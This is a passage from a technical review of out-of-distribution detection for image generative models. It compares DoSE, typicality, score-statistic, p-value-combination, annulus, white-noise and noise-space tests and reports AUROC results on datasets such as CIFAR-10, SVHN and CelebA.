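| SVHN → CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
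| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 |
| CelebA → SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 |

DoSE still improves on typicality for every pairing, but usually not by much. On CelebA → CIFAR-10, the pairing that showed the benefit of separating the two terms, it does slightly worse than the one-sided rule. On CIFAR-10 → CelebA, it does worse than random guessing, although it scored 0.976 with Glow.

Differences in how the two groups resized the faces could explain part of this, since resizing strongly affects the likelihood results on CIFAR-10 → CelebA. The models may explain the rest. Two flows can give every image the same log-likelihood but split it differently between the latent and Jacobian terms, because many mappings turn the same data into a Gaussian. The extra information DoSE gets from a flow therefore depends on which mapping training found, and a better likelihood does not guarantee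 a more useful split.

On damaged images, DoSE's average AUROC over the 19 kinds of corruption was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for typicality. For frost, where testing both sides had lowered the AUROC to 0.71, DoSE raised it to 0.91. But the AUROC stayed at 0.49 for fog and reached only 0.65 for JPEG compression.

DoSE also shares some of the typicality score's false alarms. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset and SVHN as the out-of-distribution one, most of the 150 images DoSE ranked most anomalous came from CIFAR-10. They included plain images with very high likelihoods and busy images with very low ones. Bomatter and colleagues attribute this to the log-likelihood being one of DoSE's three statistics.

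### Adding useless and misleading statistics

To test the risk of including every available statistic, Morningstar and colleagues added artificial statistics to the VAE's DoSE scores on FashionMNIST → MNIST. The useless ones were random numbers with the same distribution for both data sets. Adding 10,000 of them lowered the AUROC by only about 1 percent, and adding 300,000 lowered it by 0.04.

Misleading statistics, which always gave MNIST digits the most typical value possible, did more harm. About 80 to 100 of them noticeably weakened the KDE version, and about 20 did the same to the SVM version. DoSE fell below the competing methods only with roughly 300. Morningstar and colleagues conclude that users may not need to choose their statistics very carefully.

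That conclusion depends on how far apart the two data sets' scores were before the useless statistics were added. Each useless statistic adds random noise to every score, so after k of them, the noise in the difference between two inputs' scores has a standard deviation of √k nats. If OOD inputs originally scored g nats lower than in-distribution ones, the AUROC would be roughly Φ(g/√k). For the AUROC to stay at about 0.96 after 300,000 useless statistics are added, g must be around 950 nats.

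MNIST digits are thus extremely unusual under these statistics, and few realistic faults will be so obvious. With a gap of 5 nats, adding 25 useless statistics would lower the AUROC to 0.84, and adding 100 would lower it to 0.69. A short list of informative statistics is safer for detecting subtle differences.

### Choosing statistics without OOD examples

Morningstar and colleagues first hoped to rank statistics using only in-distribution data, by estimating the bias–variance bound for each. Several statistics gave indistinguishable values, so they could not tell which was most informative and combined them instead.

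A theoretical reason to use several statistics is that any single one has blind spots. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann et al., 2025) extends an earlier proof of this. If many different inputs share the same value of a statistic, one can make some of those inputs more common and others rarer without changing how often the value occurs. The statistic cannot distinguish the resulting distribution from the original. The same construction works for a list of statistics if many inputs share all the values on the list, so a longer list reduces the blind spots but does not eliminate them.

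Jaziri and colleagues therefore look for a "partially orthogonal set" of statistics that fail in different ways, instead of a single best score. Their detector, DISC, adds noise to an image at several levels, uses a diffusion model to remove it, and compares the results. It measures differences in pixels, local structure, texture, frequency, and the features of a trained network. The trained network may be insensitive to fine texture, so they pair it with texture measures that involve no learning. An isolation forest replaces the KDE. It scores points by how easily random splits separate them from the rest.

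With CIFAR-10 as training data, DISC had an average AUROC of 0.826 across five OOD sets, compared with 0.753 for a diffusion model that used only pixel error and 0.842 for the best classifier-based detector. DISC was more useful for telling kinds of OOD input apart. A small network trained on labelled examples of each kind identified the kind from DISC's statistics with 71 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent from that classifier-based detector's single score. Combining the scores of all the standard detectors gave almost the same accuracy as DISC on CIFAR-10 (71 percent), but on ImageNet DISC was clearly ahead, with 62 percent against 34. DISC is also slower, because it has to denoise each image at many noise levels.

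With a diffusion model, the statistics can also describe the path that carries an image to noise. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) introduces DiffPath, which has one version that uses only the path's curvature and another that uses six statistics, including measures of how fast the path changes. Such statistics can pick up accidental differences in how images were prepared. Bomatter and colleagues report that DiffPath's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999 when its designers enlarged the smaller images to match the larger ones, and 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones instead. Users should therefore check that a new statistic isn't just detecting resizing before they trust it.

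Some detectors use OOD examples to learn how a shift changes the statistics, instead of guessing. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) describes 19 path statistics for molecular structures. Many of them change together under a shift, as paths become longer, less smooth and less efficient, so adding 19 log-densities would count the same evidence many times. The method therefore compresses the statistics into fewer dimensions, fits one density to in-distribution examples and another to OOD examples, and scores each new structure by the ratio of the two. Unlike DoSE, this ratio distinguishes changes that are typical of OOD data from those that are not, but it requires samples from the shift to be detected.

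Users without such samples can make rough substitutes by damaging their own held-out data. A hospital could blur scans, change their contrast or simulate a faulty sensor, then drop any statistic that duplicates another or responds to none of these faults. It should set the final threshold on undamaged scans that it did not use for this selection. The remaining statistics may still miss faults that the hospital did not simulate.

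## Combining tests through their p-values

DoSE ignores whether a statistic is unusually high or low. Bergamin and colleagues use that information by combining the p-values of two statistics that rise on unusual inputs, the typicality score and Rao's score statistic. Both statistics work with any generative model whose log-likelihood has a gradient, so the method does not need parts that only some models have, such as an encoder or a Jacobian term.

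### The score statistic

Training adjusts a model's parameters θ (the weights of the network) until no small change would raise the average log-likelihood of the training data. At that point the gradients of individual training inputs point in different directions and average to zero. If a new input has an unusually large gradient, the model would have to change a lot to fit it. The score test, which the statistician C. R. Rao published in 1948, measures the size of this gradient:

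S = gᵀ I⁻¹ g, where g = ∇ log p(x) with respect to θ

The matrix I is the Fisher information, the average of ggᵀ over inputs drawn from the model. It sets the scale for each parameter's gradient. A gradient of 5 is large for a weight whose gradients are usually near 0.1, but ordinary for one whose gradients are usually near 10.

The coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has one parameter, θ = 0.9. Each head adds 1/0.9, or 1.11, to the gradient, and each tail subtracts 1/0.1, or 10. Ninety heads and ten tails cancel, so S is 0. For 100 heads, the gradient is 111 and the Fisher information of 100 tosses is 1,111. S is then 111²/1,111, or about 11.1, which is high because S averages 1 for this coin.

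A neural network has too many parameters for the full matrix. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, calculate that their Glow, with about 44 million parameters, would need 7,700 terabytes to store it. The cost of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of parameters, and an inverse may not exist, because different weights can define the same distribution. Bergamin and colleagues therefore keep only the diagonal:

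S ≈ Σ gᵢ² / (Fᵢ + 10⁻⁸)

Fᵢ is the average of gᵢ² over the training data, and the small constant prevents division by values near zero. Using only these diagonal entries ignores every relationship between weights. Bergamin and colleagues recall that Yann LeCun called a similar approximation "outrageously simplifying" in 1987, and they suspect that this simplification explains why the statistic does worse in their larger models. When Dauncey and colleagues computed small blocks of the matrix, the diagonal entries were on average about five times as large as the off-diagonal ones. This partly supports the approximation, but a layer with 1,000 weights has 999 off-diagonal entries for each diagonal one, so together they may still matter. Dauncey and colleagues also object to the constant, because it can erase the information from layers whose gradients are much smaller than 10⁻⁸.

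The plain gradient norm, without the scaling, is riskier. On CIFAR-10 → SVHN it had a higher AUROC than the score statistic with all five models. But on SVHN → CIFAR-10 with a hierarchical VAE, its AUROC was 0.101, compared with 0.986 for the score statistic.

Three other classical tests (the likelihood-ratio, Wald and gradient tests) require refitting the model to every new input. Bergamin and colleagues tried to approximate the refitting for the Wald and gradient tests with a few optimisation steps, but the updates were too unstable. The score test needs only one gradient per input, although computing gradients one input at a time is slow.

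The gradient has the advantage over the likelihood that it does not depend on the images' colour system. Converting images from one colour system to another changes log p(x) by an amount that depends on the image but not on θ. Dauncey and colleagues point out that taking the gradient with respect to θ removes this amount.

### Typicality and the score test as kernel tests

Like typicality, the score statistic is closely tied to maximum mean discrepancy. For a chosen feature Φ, the discrepancy is

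‖ average of Φ over the training data − average of Φ over the new inputs ‖

If Φ(x) is log p(x), this is the typicality statistic. If Φ(x) is the gradient scaled by I^(−1/2), the training average is close to zero, so the result is essentially the square root of the score statistic. For each input, the score test therefore compares one number per parameter instead of the single number that typicality compares.

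Bergamin and colleagues computed both the score statistic and the full discrepancy, which includes the training average. On FashionMNIST → MNIST, the two statistics' AUROCs differed by less than 0.01 for four of five models and by 0.02 for the other. The researchers chose the score statistic because it is simpler.

### Where each test fails

Bergamin and colleagues show with two examples that the tests have different blind spots. In both, the in-distribution data come from a standard Gaussian in D dimensions, and the model has learned it perfectly, with the mean as its only parameter. The gradient for an input x is then x itself, and for n inputs the statistics are

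S = ‖x₁ + … + xₙ‖²

T = | (‖x₁‖² + … + ‖xₙ‖²)/(2n) − D/2 |

In the first example, the OOD inputs come from the same Gaussian, restricted to the region where every coordinate is positive. The typicality test cannot detect them, because removing the minus signs from a vector does not change its length. The score test can detect them when it is given two at a time. When two in-distribution inputs are added, coordinates with opposite signs partly cancel, and for D = 100, S averages 200 with a standard deviation of about 28. All-positive inputs have no such cancellation, so S averages about 327 for a pair. A single all-positive input would pass both tests, because S and T then depend only on its length.

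The second example is a single input at the mean. Its gradient is zero, so S takes its lowest possible value and the score test does not flag it. The typicality test flags it easily because it lies at the centre of the Gaussian shell.

### From two p-values to one

The procedure for a single input has five steps:

1. Go through the training data once to compute the average log-likelihood and the average squared gradient of each weight.
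2. Compute T and S for every held-out input. Bergamin and colleagues held out 3,000 images for most data sets.
3. Compute T and S for the new input. The p-value of each is the share of held-out values that are at least as large.
4. Combine the p-values with Fisher's method, X² = −2 Σ ln p.
5. Compare X² with a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, where k is the number of tests.

For in-distribution inputs, each p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and −2 ln p then follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. Adding k independent values gives 2k degrees. With two tests, the combined p-value has a simple formula:

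p = p₁p₂ (1 − ln p₁p₂)

Suppose an input has p-values of 0.04 for typicality and 0.10 for the score test. Their product is 0.004, X² is 11.04, and the combined p-value is 0.004 × 6.52, or about 0.026, which is stronger evidence than either test gives alone. Using the product as the p-value would overstate the evidence, because the product of two independent p-values is 0.004 or less for 2.6 percent of in-distribution inputs. If the second p-value were 0.60, the combined p-value would be 0.11, so adding an uninformative test can weaken the evidence from a useful one.

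Step 3 as written can produce a p-value of zero, whose logarithm is infinite. Bates and colleagues avoid this by adding one to both the count and the number of held-out inputs. With 3,000 held-out images, the smallest possible p-value is then 1/3,001. For the input at the centre of the Gaussian, the typicality test gives this smallest value and the score test gives 1. The combined p-value is 0.003, which is still low enough to flag the input.

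### Are the tests independent?

Fisher's method assumes that the tests are independent. If someone ran one test twice and entered its p-value of 0.04 both times, the method would return a combined p-value of 0.012, although the second run added no evidence.

Bergamin and colleagues checked the assumption with a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST. The correlation between the two statistics on held-out data was −0.014, and a histogram of X² for in-distribution images followed the expected chi-squared curve. The histogram is the better evidence, because two statistics can be uncorrelated but still dependent. In the Gaussian example, S completely determines T for a single input, but their correlation is only about 0.02 in 3,072 dimensions because T is large both when S is very high and when it is very low. In that example, Fisher's method with an intended false-alarm rate of 1 percent would flag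 about 2.6 percent of in-distribution inputs.

A safer choice is to treat X² as an ordinary score and set its threshold on a second held-out set. This gives the intended false-alarm rate even if the tests are dependent.

Other ways of combining p-values put more weight on the smallest one. The harmonic mean of two p-values is 2p₁p₂/(p₁ + p₂). If the same test is entered twice with a p-value of 0.04, the result is still 0.04, so the evidence is not counted twice. For 0.04 and 0.10, the result is 0.057. On FashionMNIST → MNIST, Fisher's method had a higher AUROC than the harmonic mean for four of five models, as Bergamin and colleagues expected for nearly independent tests.

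Tippett's method uses only the smallest p-value, m, and corrects for its being the smallest of k. If the tests are independent, the combined p-value is 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ. The method is weaker than Fisher's when both p-values are moderately low. For example, it combines 0.04 and 0.10 into 0.078. But for 0.001 and 0.60 it gives 0.002, compared with 0.005 for Fisher's method. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses it because the kind of shift is unknown in advance, so any fixed weighting of detectors will do poorly on some shift.

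Researchers also combine p-values without a generative model. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes a detector that computes a p-value for each class, layer and channel of a classifier and combines them using two methods, including Fisher's.

### Results for one input and for two

Bergamin and colleagues compared Fisher's method with each statistic alone and with a DoSE-style combination, which adds KDE log-densities for the same two statistics. Each cell gives the AUROC for one input, then for two:

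| Model | Typicality | Score statistic | Fisher's method | DoSE-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FashionMNIST → MNIST** | | | | |
| PixelCNN++ with dropout | 0.831 / 0.951 | 0.882 / 0.983 | 0.937 / 0.993 | 0.882 / 0.991 |
| PixelCNN++ without dropout | 0.758 / 0.908 | 0.938 / 0.985 | 0.954 / 0.992 | 0.938 / 0.992 |
| Glow, RMSProp | 0.481 / 0.619 | 0.911 / 0.959 | 0.860 / 0.919 | 0.890 / 0.720 |
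| Glow, Adam | 0.699 / 0.853 | 0.875 / 0.972 | 0.884 / 0.971 | 0.875 / 0.974 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.488 / 0.663 | 0.958 / 0.988 | 0.938 / 0.984 | 0.950 / 0.989 |
| **CIFAR-10 → SVHN** | | | | |
| PixelCNN++, own training | 0.646 / 0.768 | 0.641 / 0.656 | 0.683 / 0.780 | 0.657 / 0.705 |
| PixelCNN++, downloaded | 0.650 / 0.772 | 0.707 / 0.724 | 0.730 / 0.823 | 0.724 / 0.785 |
| Glow, RMSProp | 0.865 / 0.950 | 0.794 / 0.862 | 0.868 / 0.954 | 0.851 / 0.938 |
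| Glow, Adam | 0.862 / 0.948 | 0.766 / 0.837 | 0.861 / 0.952 | 0.859 / 0.933 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.868 / 0.962 | 0.734 / 0.775 | 0.860 / 0.956 | 0.818 / 0.913 |

The score statistic is better on the clothing models and typicality is usually better on CIFAR-10, so a user who had to pick one in advance could easily pick the worse one. Fisher's method beats the better of the two in six of the ten single-input rows and usually comes close in the others. Its average AUROC over the ten rows is 0.86, compared with 0.84 for the DoSE-style combination, 0.82 for the score statistic and 0.71 for typicality.

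Combining the tests can give a lower AUROC than using the better one alone. On FashionMNIST → MNIST with the Glow trained by RMSProp, typicality ranks single inputs slightly worse than chance, and including it lowers the score statistic's AUROC from 0.911 to 0.860. With a poor model, the score statistic can be the test that lowers the result. For a mixture of 50 Gaussians fitted to CIFAR-10, the score statistic has an AUROC of 0.351 on SVHN, and combining it with typicality lowers typicality's AUROC from 0.676 to 0.610.

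On CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100, Fisher's method reached an AUROC of only 0.554 to 0.588 for single inputs, so combining two tests does not solve the hardest pairing either. Results on CelebA still depend on how the photographs are resized. With the Glow model trained with Adam, the combined AUROC was 0.482 after bilinear resizing and 0.902 after nearest-neighbour resizing.

A further comparison tested Fisher's method against DoSE with its original model-specific statistics. Each method scored higher in four of the eight pairings. On CIFAR-10 → SVHN with Glow, DoSE scored 0.782 and Fisher's method 0.861, although Morningstar and colleagues had obtained 0.973 with the KDE version of DoSE on their own Glow model.

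### Differences between training runs

Training choices that weaken one statistic can strengthen the other. On FashionMNIST, using dropout in PixelCNN++ raises the typicality test's AUROC for single inputs but lowers the score statistic's, and replacing Adam with RMSProp in Glow does the reverse. Because these changes partly offset each other, the combined test's AUROC changes by only about 0.02 in each case.

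Detection performance can differ even between two checkpoints from the same training run. Bergamin and colleagues compared two checkpoints of a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 with RMSProp, both at 3.62 bits per dimension. On SVHN, the score statistic had an AUROC of 0.794 with one and 0.689 with the other, while the combined test had 0.868 and 0.828. Across five retrained hierarchical VAEs, the combined test had a mean AUROC of 0.884 on the same pair of datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.014. A difference of one or two hundredths between methods may therefore be due only to variation in training.

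The length of training also affects detection. Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with immature Models*, tested Glow with a method from Dauncey and colleagues that measures the gradient separately in each layer, fits a normal distribution to the logarithm of its squared norm, and adds the log-densities. On SVHN → ImageNet, the AUROC for single images fell from 0.983 after ten passes through the training data to 0.909 after 250. On ImageNet → SVHN, it rose from 0.895 after 40 passes to 0.999 after 250.

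Montazeran and Köthe conclude that partly trained models mostly match or beat fully trained ones. However, they report one early checkpoint out of ten candidates for each training set and number of inputs. A user without OOD examples would not know which one to pick.

### Controlling the false discovery rate

Someone who screens a large collection usually cares about how many of the flagged inputs are OOD. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines the false discovery rate as "the expected proportion of false rejections", which here means the expected share of flagged inputs that are in-distribution. The false-alarm rate is instead the share of in-distribution inputs that the test flags. In the earlier example of 1,000 batches with one OOD batch, the false-alarm rate was 1 percent, but ten of the 11 alarms, or 91 percent, were false.

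The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate to a chosen level α. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with αk/m. It then finds the largest k whose p-value is within its limit and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. With five inputs and α = 0.05:

| Rank k | p-value | Limit, 0.05 × k/5 | Within limit? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
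| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.02 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.03 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | no | no |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.05 | no | no |

The procedure flags three inputs. It flags the second, even though its p-value exceeds its limit, because the third input's p-value is within its limit. A plain cutoff at 0.05 would have flagged four.

Bergamin and colleagues confuse the false-alarm rate with the false discovery rate. They write that the procedure keeps "the rate of inliers that are classified as outliers" below α, which describes the false-alarm rate. As evidence, they plot the type-I error against α and note that it stays below α. But a plain cutoff at α would also achieve that, so the plot does not show whether the procedure controls false discoveries.

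In Bergamin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the procedure flagged only five images for α below 0.2, all of them in-distribution. The false-alarm rate was tiny, at five of about 7,000 in-distribution test images, but every discovery was false. They advise using the procedure only with a test strong enough to make few false discoveries.

The procedure also needs a large held-out set. To flag one isolated input among 1,000 at α = 0.05, it needs a p-value of 0.00005 or less, and a p-value computed directly from held-out counts can be that small only with at least 19,999 held-out inputs. With 3,000 held-out inputs, the procedure flags nothing unless at least seven of the tested inputs share the smallest possible p-value. Fisher's method can produce smaller p-values from the same data, but they depend on the independence assumption, which is hardest to check when p-values are this small.

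The p-values of different inputs are not independent, because they are all computed from the same held-out set. If the held-out scores happen to be low, every new input looks more suspicious. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works on average under this kind of dependence. They also show that Fisher's method fails when used to pool the p-values of many inputs into one test of the whole collection. With three times as many new inputs as held-out ones, an intended false-alarm rate of 5 percent becomes about 20 percent. The problem is negligible with ten new inputs and 5,000 held-out ones.

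### Choosing between p-values and densities

Combining p-values works best with a few roughly independent statistics that rise on OOD inputs. It needs no kernel bandwidth, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can use its output directly. If a statistic can either rise or fall on OOD inputs, it needs a two-sided p-value or must be converted to its distance from its average, as in the typicality score. A density estimate can use such a statistic without either step.

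When there are many statistics, Fisher's method can miss an input that is extreme on only one of them. With 3,000 held-out inputs, one statistic can add at most 16 to X². A 1 percent test on two statistics flags inputs whose X² exceeds 13.3, so one extreme value is enough. With ten statistics, the threshold is 37.6 and the other nine add about 18 on average, so the total usually falls short. Tippett's method is better suited to that case. A density estimate also doesn't limit how much one statistic can contribute.

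Dauncey and colleagues tested both approaches on the 1,353 layers of a Glow model. Adding log-densities gave an average AUROC of 0.852 over 20 pairings, and Fisher's method gave 0.790. They suspect adding log-densities handles the correlation between neighbouring layers better. But more than two-fifths of the gap comes from one pairing, ImageNet → GTSRB (photographs of traffic signs), where the AUROC was 0.997 with log-densities and 0.448 with Fisher's method.

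The model also matters here, since the density version beat typicality on 17 of the 20 single-input pairings with Glow but on only 10 with diffusion models. On CIFAR-10 → SVHN with a diffusion model, typicality had an AUROC of 0.901, compared with 0.557 for the layer-wise gradients. For newer models, gradients are therefore useful as a second test but replace the likelihood poorly.

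## Testing in latent, residual or feature space

The tests so far score an image by its log-likelihood, the parts of that likelihood or its gradient. A test can instead use the noise vector that a flow maps the image to, or an autoregressive model's prediction error at each pixel. It can also fit a density to features from a pretrained network. Out-of-distribution images that are indistinguishable from the training data in one of these spaces may be easy to detect in another.

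### Distance from the shell

If a flow such as Glow is well trained, in-distribution images have noise vectors z close to the Gaussian shell of radius √d. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, turned this into the annulus test, which scores an image by

| ‖z‖ − √d |

This is a typicality test on the latent term of the log-likelihood, because log p(z) depends only on the length of z. The test ignores the Jacobian term.

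For a 32 × 32 colour image, √d is 55.4, and the length of a standard Gaussian draw has a standard deviation of about 0.7. But the Glow models that Choi and colleagues trained mapped CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA images to latent vectors with average lengths between 42 and 54, which is 2 to 19 standard deviations below √d. A test that measures distance from √d can therefore rank OOD images as more typical than training images, as it would if training images averaged 50 and OOD images averaged 54. Measuring distance from the average length for held-out images would avoid this problem.

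Nalisnick and colleagues ran a batch version of the annulus test in their 2019 comparison, with thresholds from the same bootstrap. These are detection rates with Glow:

| Pairing | Typicality, M = 2 | Annulus, M = 2 | Typicality, M = 25 | Annulus, M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 14% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| FashionMNIST → NotMNIST | 8% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 98% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
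| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 42% | 9% | 100% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10 → ImageNet | 64% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet → SVHN | 78% | 0% | 100% | 16% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 2% | 3% | 74% | 57% |

The annulus test flagged 96 percent of NotMNIST pairs, which the typicality test mostly missed, but it never flagged MNIST at any batch size. This is below its false-alarm rate of 1 to 3 percent, which suggests that the lengths of the digits' noise vectors are closer to √d than those of the clothing images.

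Nalisnick and colleagues were surprised because the two tests are so closely related. They suggest that the latent vectors may not be Gaussian and that the Jacobian term may contain the missing information. The NotMNIST result fits the cancelling shifts described for DoSE, with the Jacobian term partly offsetting a large change in the latent term in the total.

### What a single length leaves out

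*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty* (Osada, Takahashi and colleagues, 2022) argues that the annulus test fails because it reduces a vector to its length. For example, the five-dimensional vector (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0) lies exactly on the shell. The paper calls its first coordinate extremely improbable, but about one draw in 40 has a first coordinate at least that far from zero. The example works better in 3,072 dimensions, where the equivalent vector has one coordinate of 55.4 and zeros everywhere else.

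Osada and colleagues also found a real case with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. For one kind, the annulus test had an AUROC of 0.511 on CIFAR-10. When they split the noise vectors into blocks of 2,688 and 384 coordinates, both blocks had unusual lengths, but the two deviations cancelled in the length of the whole vector.

Their remedy uses the whole vector to compute the reconstruction error ‖x − f⁻¹(f(x))‖, where f is the flow's map from image to noise. This error would be zero in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the flow can magnify the rounding errors. The magnification should be greatest away from the thin region of image space that the training data occupy, because the model's density changes abruptly there. The reconstruction error should therefore be larger for OOD images.

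To increase the contrast, they move z towards the shell before mapping it back, by a distance of

λ ((‖z‖ − √d) / √d)²

With the CIFAR-10 setting of λ = 50, a vector one standard deviation from the shell moves by about 0.008. A vector of length 63.9, the median for one set of adversarial examples, moves by about 1.2, so the returned image differs much more from the original.

| Test | Annulus | Reconstruction error | With the added shift |
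|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average of 11 OOD sets | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 → adversarial examples | 0.511 | 0.961 | 0.950 |
| TinyImageNet, average of 10 OOD sets | 0.887 | 0.799 | 0.974 |
| TinyImageNet → CelebA | 0.975 | 0.467 | 0.956 |

(TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 64 × 64 images. The figures are AUROCs for single images.)

The reconstruction error and the shift compensate for each other's failures here. However, the OOD sets did not include SVHN, where the annulus test had done badly in 2019. The method also needs a second pass through the flow and a value for λ, which Osada and colleagues chose by experiment and doubled for the larger images. They expect the method to miss adversarial examples designed to be both near the training data and typical in the latent space.

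### Testing what an autoregressive model cannot predict

A flow that makes every coordinate independent may be much harder to learn than one that produces realistic pictures. Wang and colleagues offer this as a possible reason for the annulus test's failures, and they test for a weaker property. A sequence is white noise if its values have mean 0 and variance 1 and no two positions are correlated. Their procedure is:

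1. Read the image as a sequence of pixel values x₁, …, x_d.
2. Predict each value from the earlier ones with an autoregressive model and subtract the prediction.
3. Divide each remainder by its usual standard deviation to get the residuals T₁, …, T_d.
4. For each lag l, compute the autocorrelation ρ̂ₗ, the average of Tₜ × Tₜ₊ₗ along the sequence.
5. Add the squares to get the Box–Pierce statistic, and flag the image if it exceeds a threshold set on in-distribution images:

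Q = d Σ ρ̂ₗ²

If the model is perfect, in-distribution residuals are white noise. On an OOD image, the predictions miss more of the structure, so outlines remain in the residuals. For example, Wang and colleagues show that a face is easier to see in the residuals of a model trained on CIFAR-10 than in those of one trained on faces. The test uses only the model's average prediction for each pixel, so it should still work when other parts of the density are wrong.

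For independent Gaussian residuals, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution whose mean is the number of lags. When d is 3,072, a correlation of 0.1 at a single lag adds about 31 to Q. For images of this size, the researchers use only lags that are multiples of 96, the number of values in one row, because OOD residuals correlate most strongly with those directly above and below. Their maximum lag of 1,200 leaves 12 lags, so Q for independent residuals has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of about 5.

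This test can detect correlations between values that a test of length cannot. For example, suppose a sequence repeats the two coordinates (T₁, T₂) of a random point on a circle of radius √2. The average of Tₜ² is exactly 1, so the vector lies on the shell and passes the annulus test. But every value equals the one two places later, so the autocorrelation at lag 2 is about 1, which alone adds about 3,072 to Q.

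Wang and colleagues compared the white-noise test with the two-sided likelihood test and with a likelihood ratio. Here the ratio compares the model's probability for an image with the probability implied by a general image compressor such as PNG, to correct for simple images that score highly under any model. These are AUROCs for single images:

| Pairing | Two-sided likelihood, autoregressive | Likelihood ratio, autoregressive | White noise, autoregressive | White noise, linear |
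|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| CelebA → SVHN | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| TinyImageNet → SVHN | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.99 |

With the autoregressive models, the white-noise test had a slightly better average rank than the likelihood ratio (1.67 against 2.00) and never fell below 0.5. The order reversed on a wider set of ten OOD data sets with a smaller PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, where the likelihood ratio ranked first (1.89 against 2.56).

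The linear version replaces the neural network with the covariances between pixels. Its average AUROC in the table is 0.90, against 0.84 for the autoregressive version. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmarks mostly test low-level detail. The linear version is a useful first test because it takes little compute and needs no deep model.

Both versions do poorly when only the subject of the picture changes. They scored 0.58 and 0.60 on the CIFAR-100 classes that do not resemble those of CIFAR-10. Applying the linear version after removing a VAE's reconstruction from the image scored 0.84. But this combination scored only 0.66 to 0.76 on three tests using synthetic pictures with closely matched backgrounds, and the VAE's one-sided likelihood did better on two of them.

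### One noise vector as a sample of thousands

In May 2026, Bomatter and colleagues proposed a detector that also uses a flow's noise vector z, but measures more than its length. If an image is in-distribution and the flow is accurate, the 3,072 coordinates of z should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A single image then provides a large sample, from which the detector computes two statistics.

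The first is the Anderson–Darling statistic, which sorts the coordinates and compares their distribution with the normal one:

A² = −d − Σ ((2i − 1)/d) [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍d+1−i₎))]

Here z₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest coordinate, and the sum runs over all d coordinates. The statistic averages about 1 for true normal draws. For the vector with one coordinate of 55.4 and zeros elsewhere, it is nearly 1,200.

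The second statistic measures dependence between coordinates. It splits the sequence of coordinates into frequencies and divides the standard deviation of their power by the mean. White noise gives a value of about 1, and any repeating pattern raises it. The repeated pair from the circle example gives at least 39, because all its power falls on two frequencies. The power spectrum carries the same information as the autocorrelations, so this works much like the Box–Pierce test but doesn't require choosing a maximum lag.

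The detector converts both statistics to ranks among held-out images and uses the higher rank. With the same flow-matching models, the AUROCs for single images were:

| Pairing | Typicality | DoSE | Noise-space test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN → CelebA | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
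| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA → SVHN | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

The gain also appears among the highest-scoring images. On CIFAR-10 → SVHN, most of the top 150 were house numbers, which was not the case with typicality or DoSE. Across the 19 kinds of image damage, the average AUROC was 0.85, up from 0.78 for DoSE. It rose from 0.65 to 0.97 on JPEG compression but fell from 0.70 to 0.60 on reduced contrast. On Gaussian noise, which both likelihood methods detect perfectly, it reached only 0.91.

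The Anderson–Darling statistic is better at detecting changes in brightness, and the power spectrum is better at detecting motion blur. The main known weakness is that the Anderson–Darling statistic raises false alarms on images with plain backgrounds, because large areas of constant colour remain visible in the noise vector, even for CIFAR-10 images. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the network's architecture causes this.

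The method needs a flow and held-out images but no likelihoods, so it does not compute the Jacobian term. Its false-alarm rate stayed close to the target on CIFAR-10 test images, but the accompanying proof gives a much looser bound. With 5,000 held-out images and 95 percent confidence, it guarantees only that a test aimed at a 1 percent false-alarm rate will stay below about 16 percent.

Passing the test does not prove that an image is in-distribution. An inaccurate flow may map an OOD image to ordinary noise. Even with a perfect flow, any number of copies of one ordinary image would pass, as they can in the batch test.

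### Likelihood in a classifier's features

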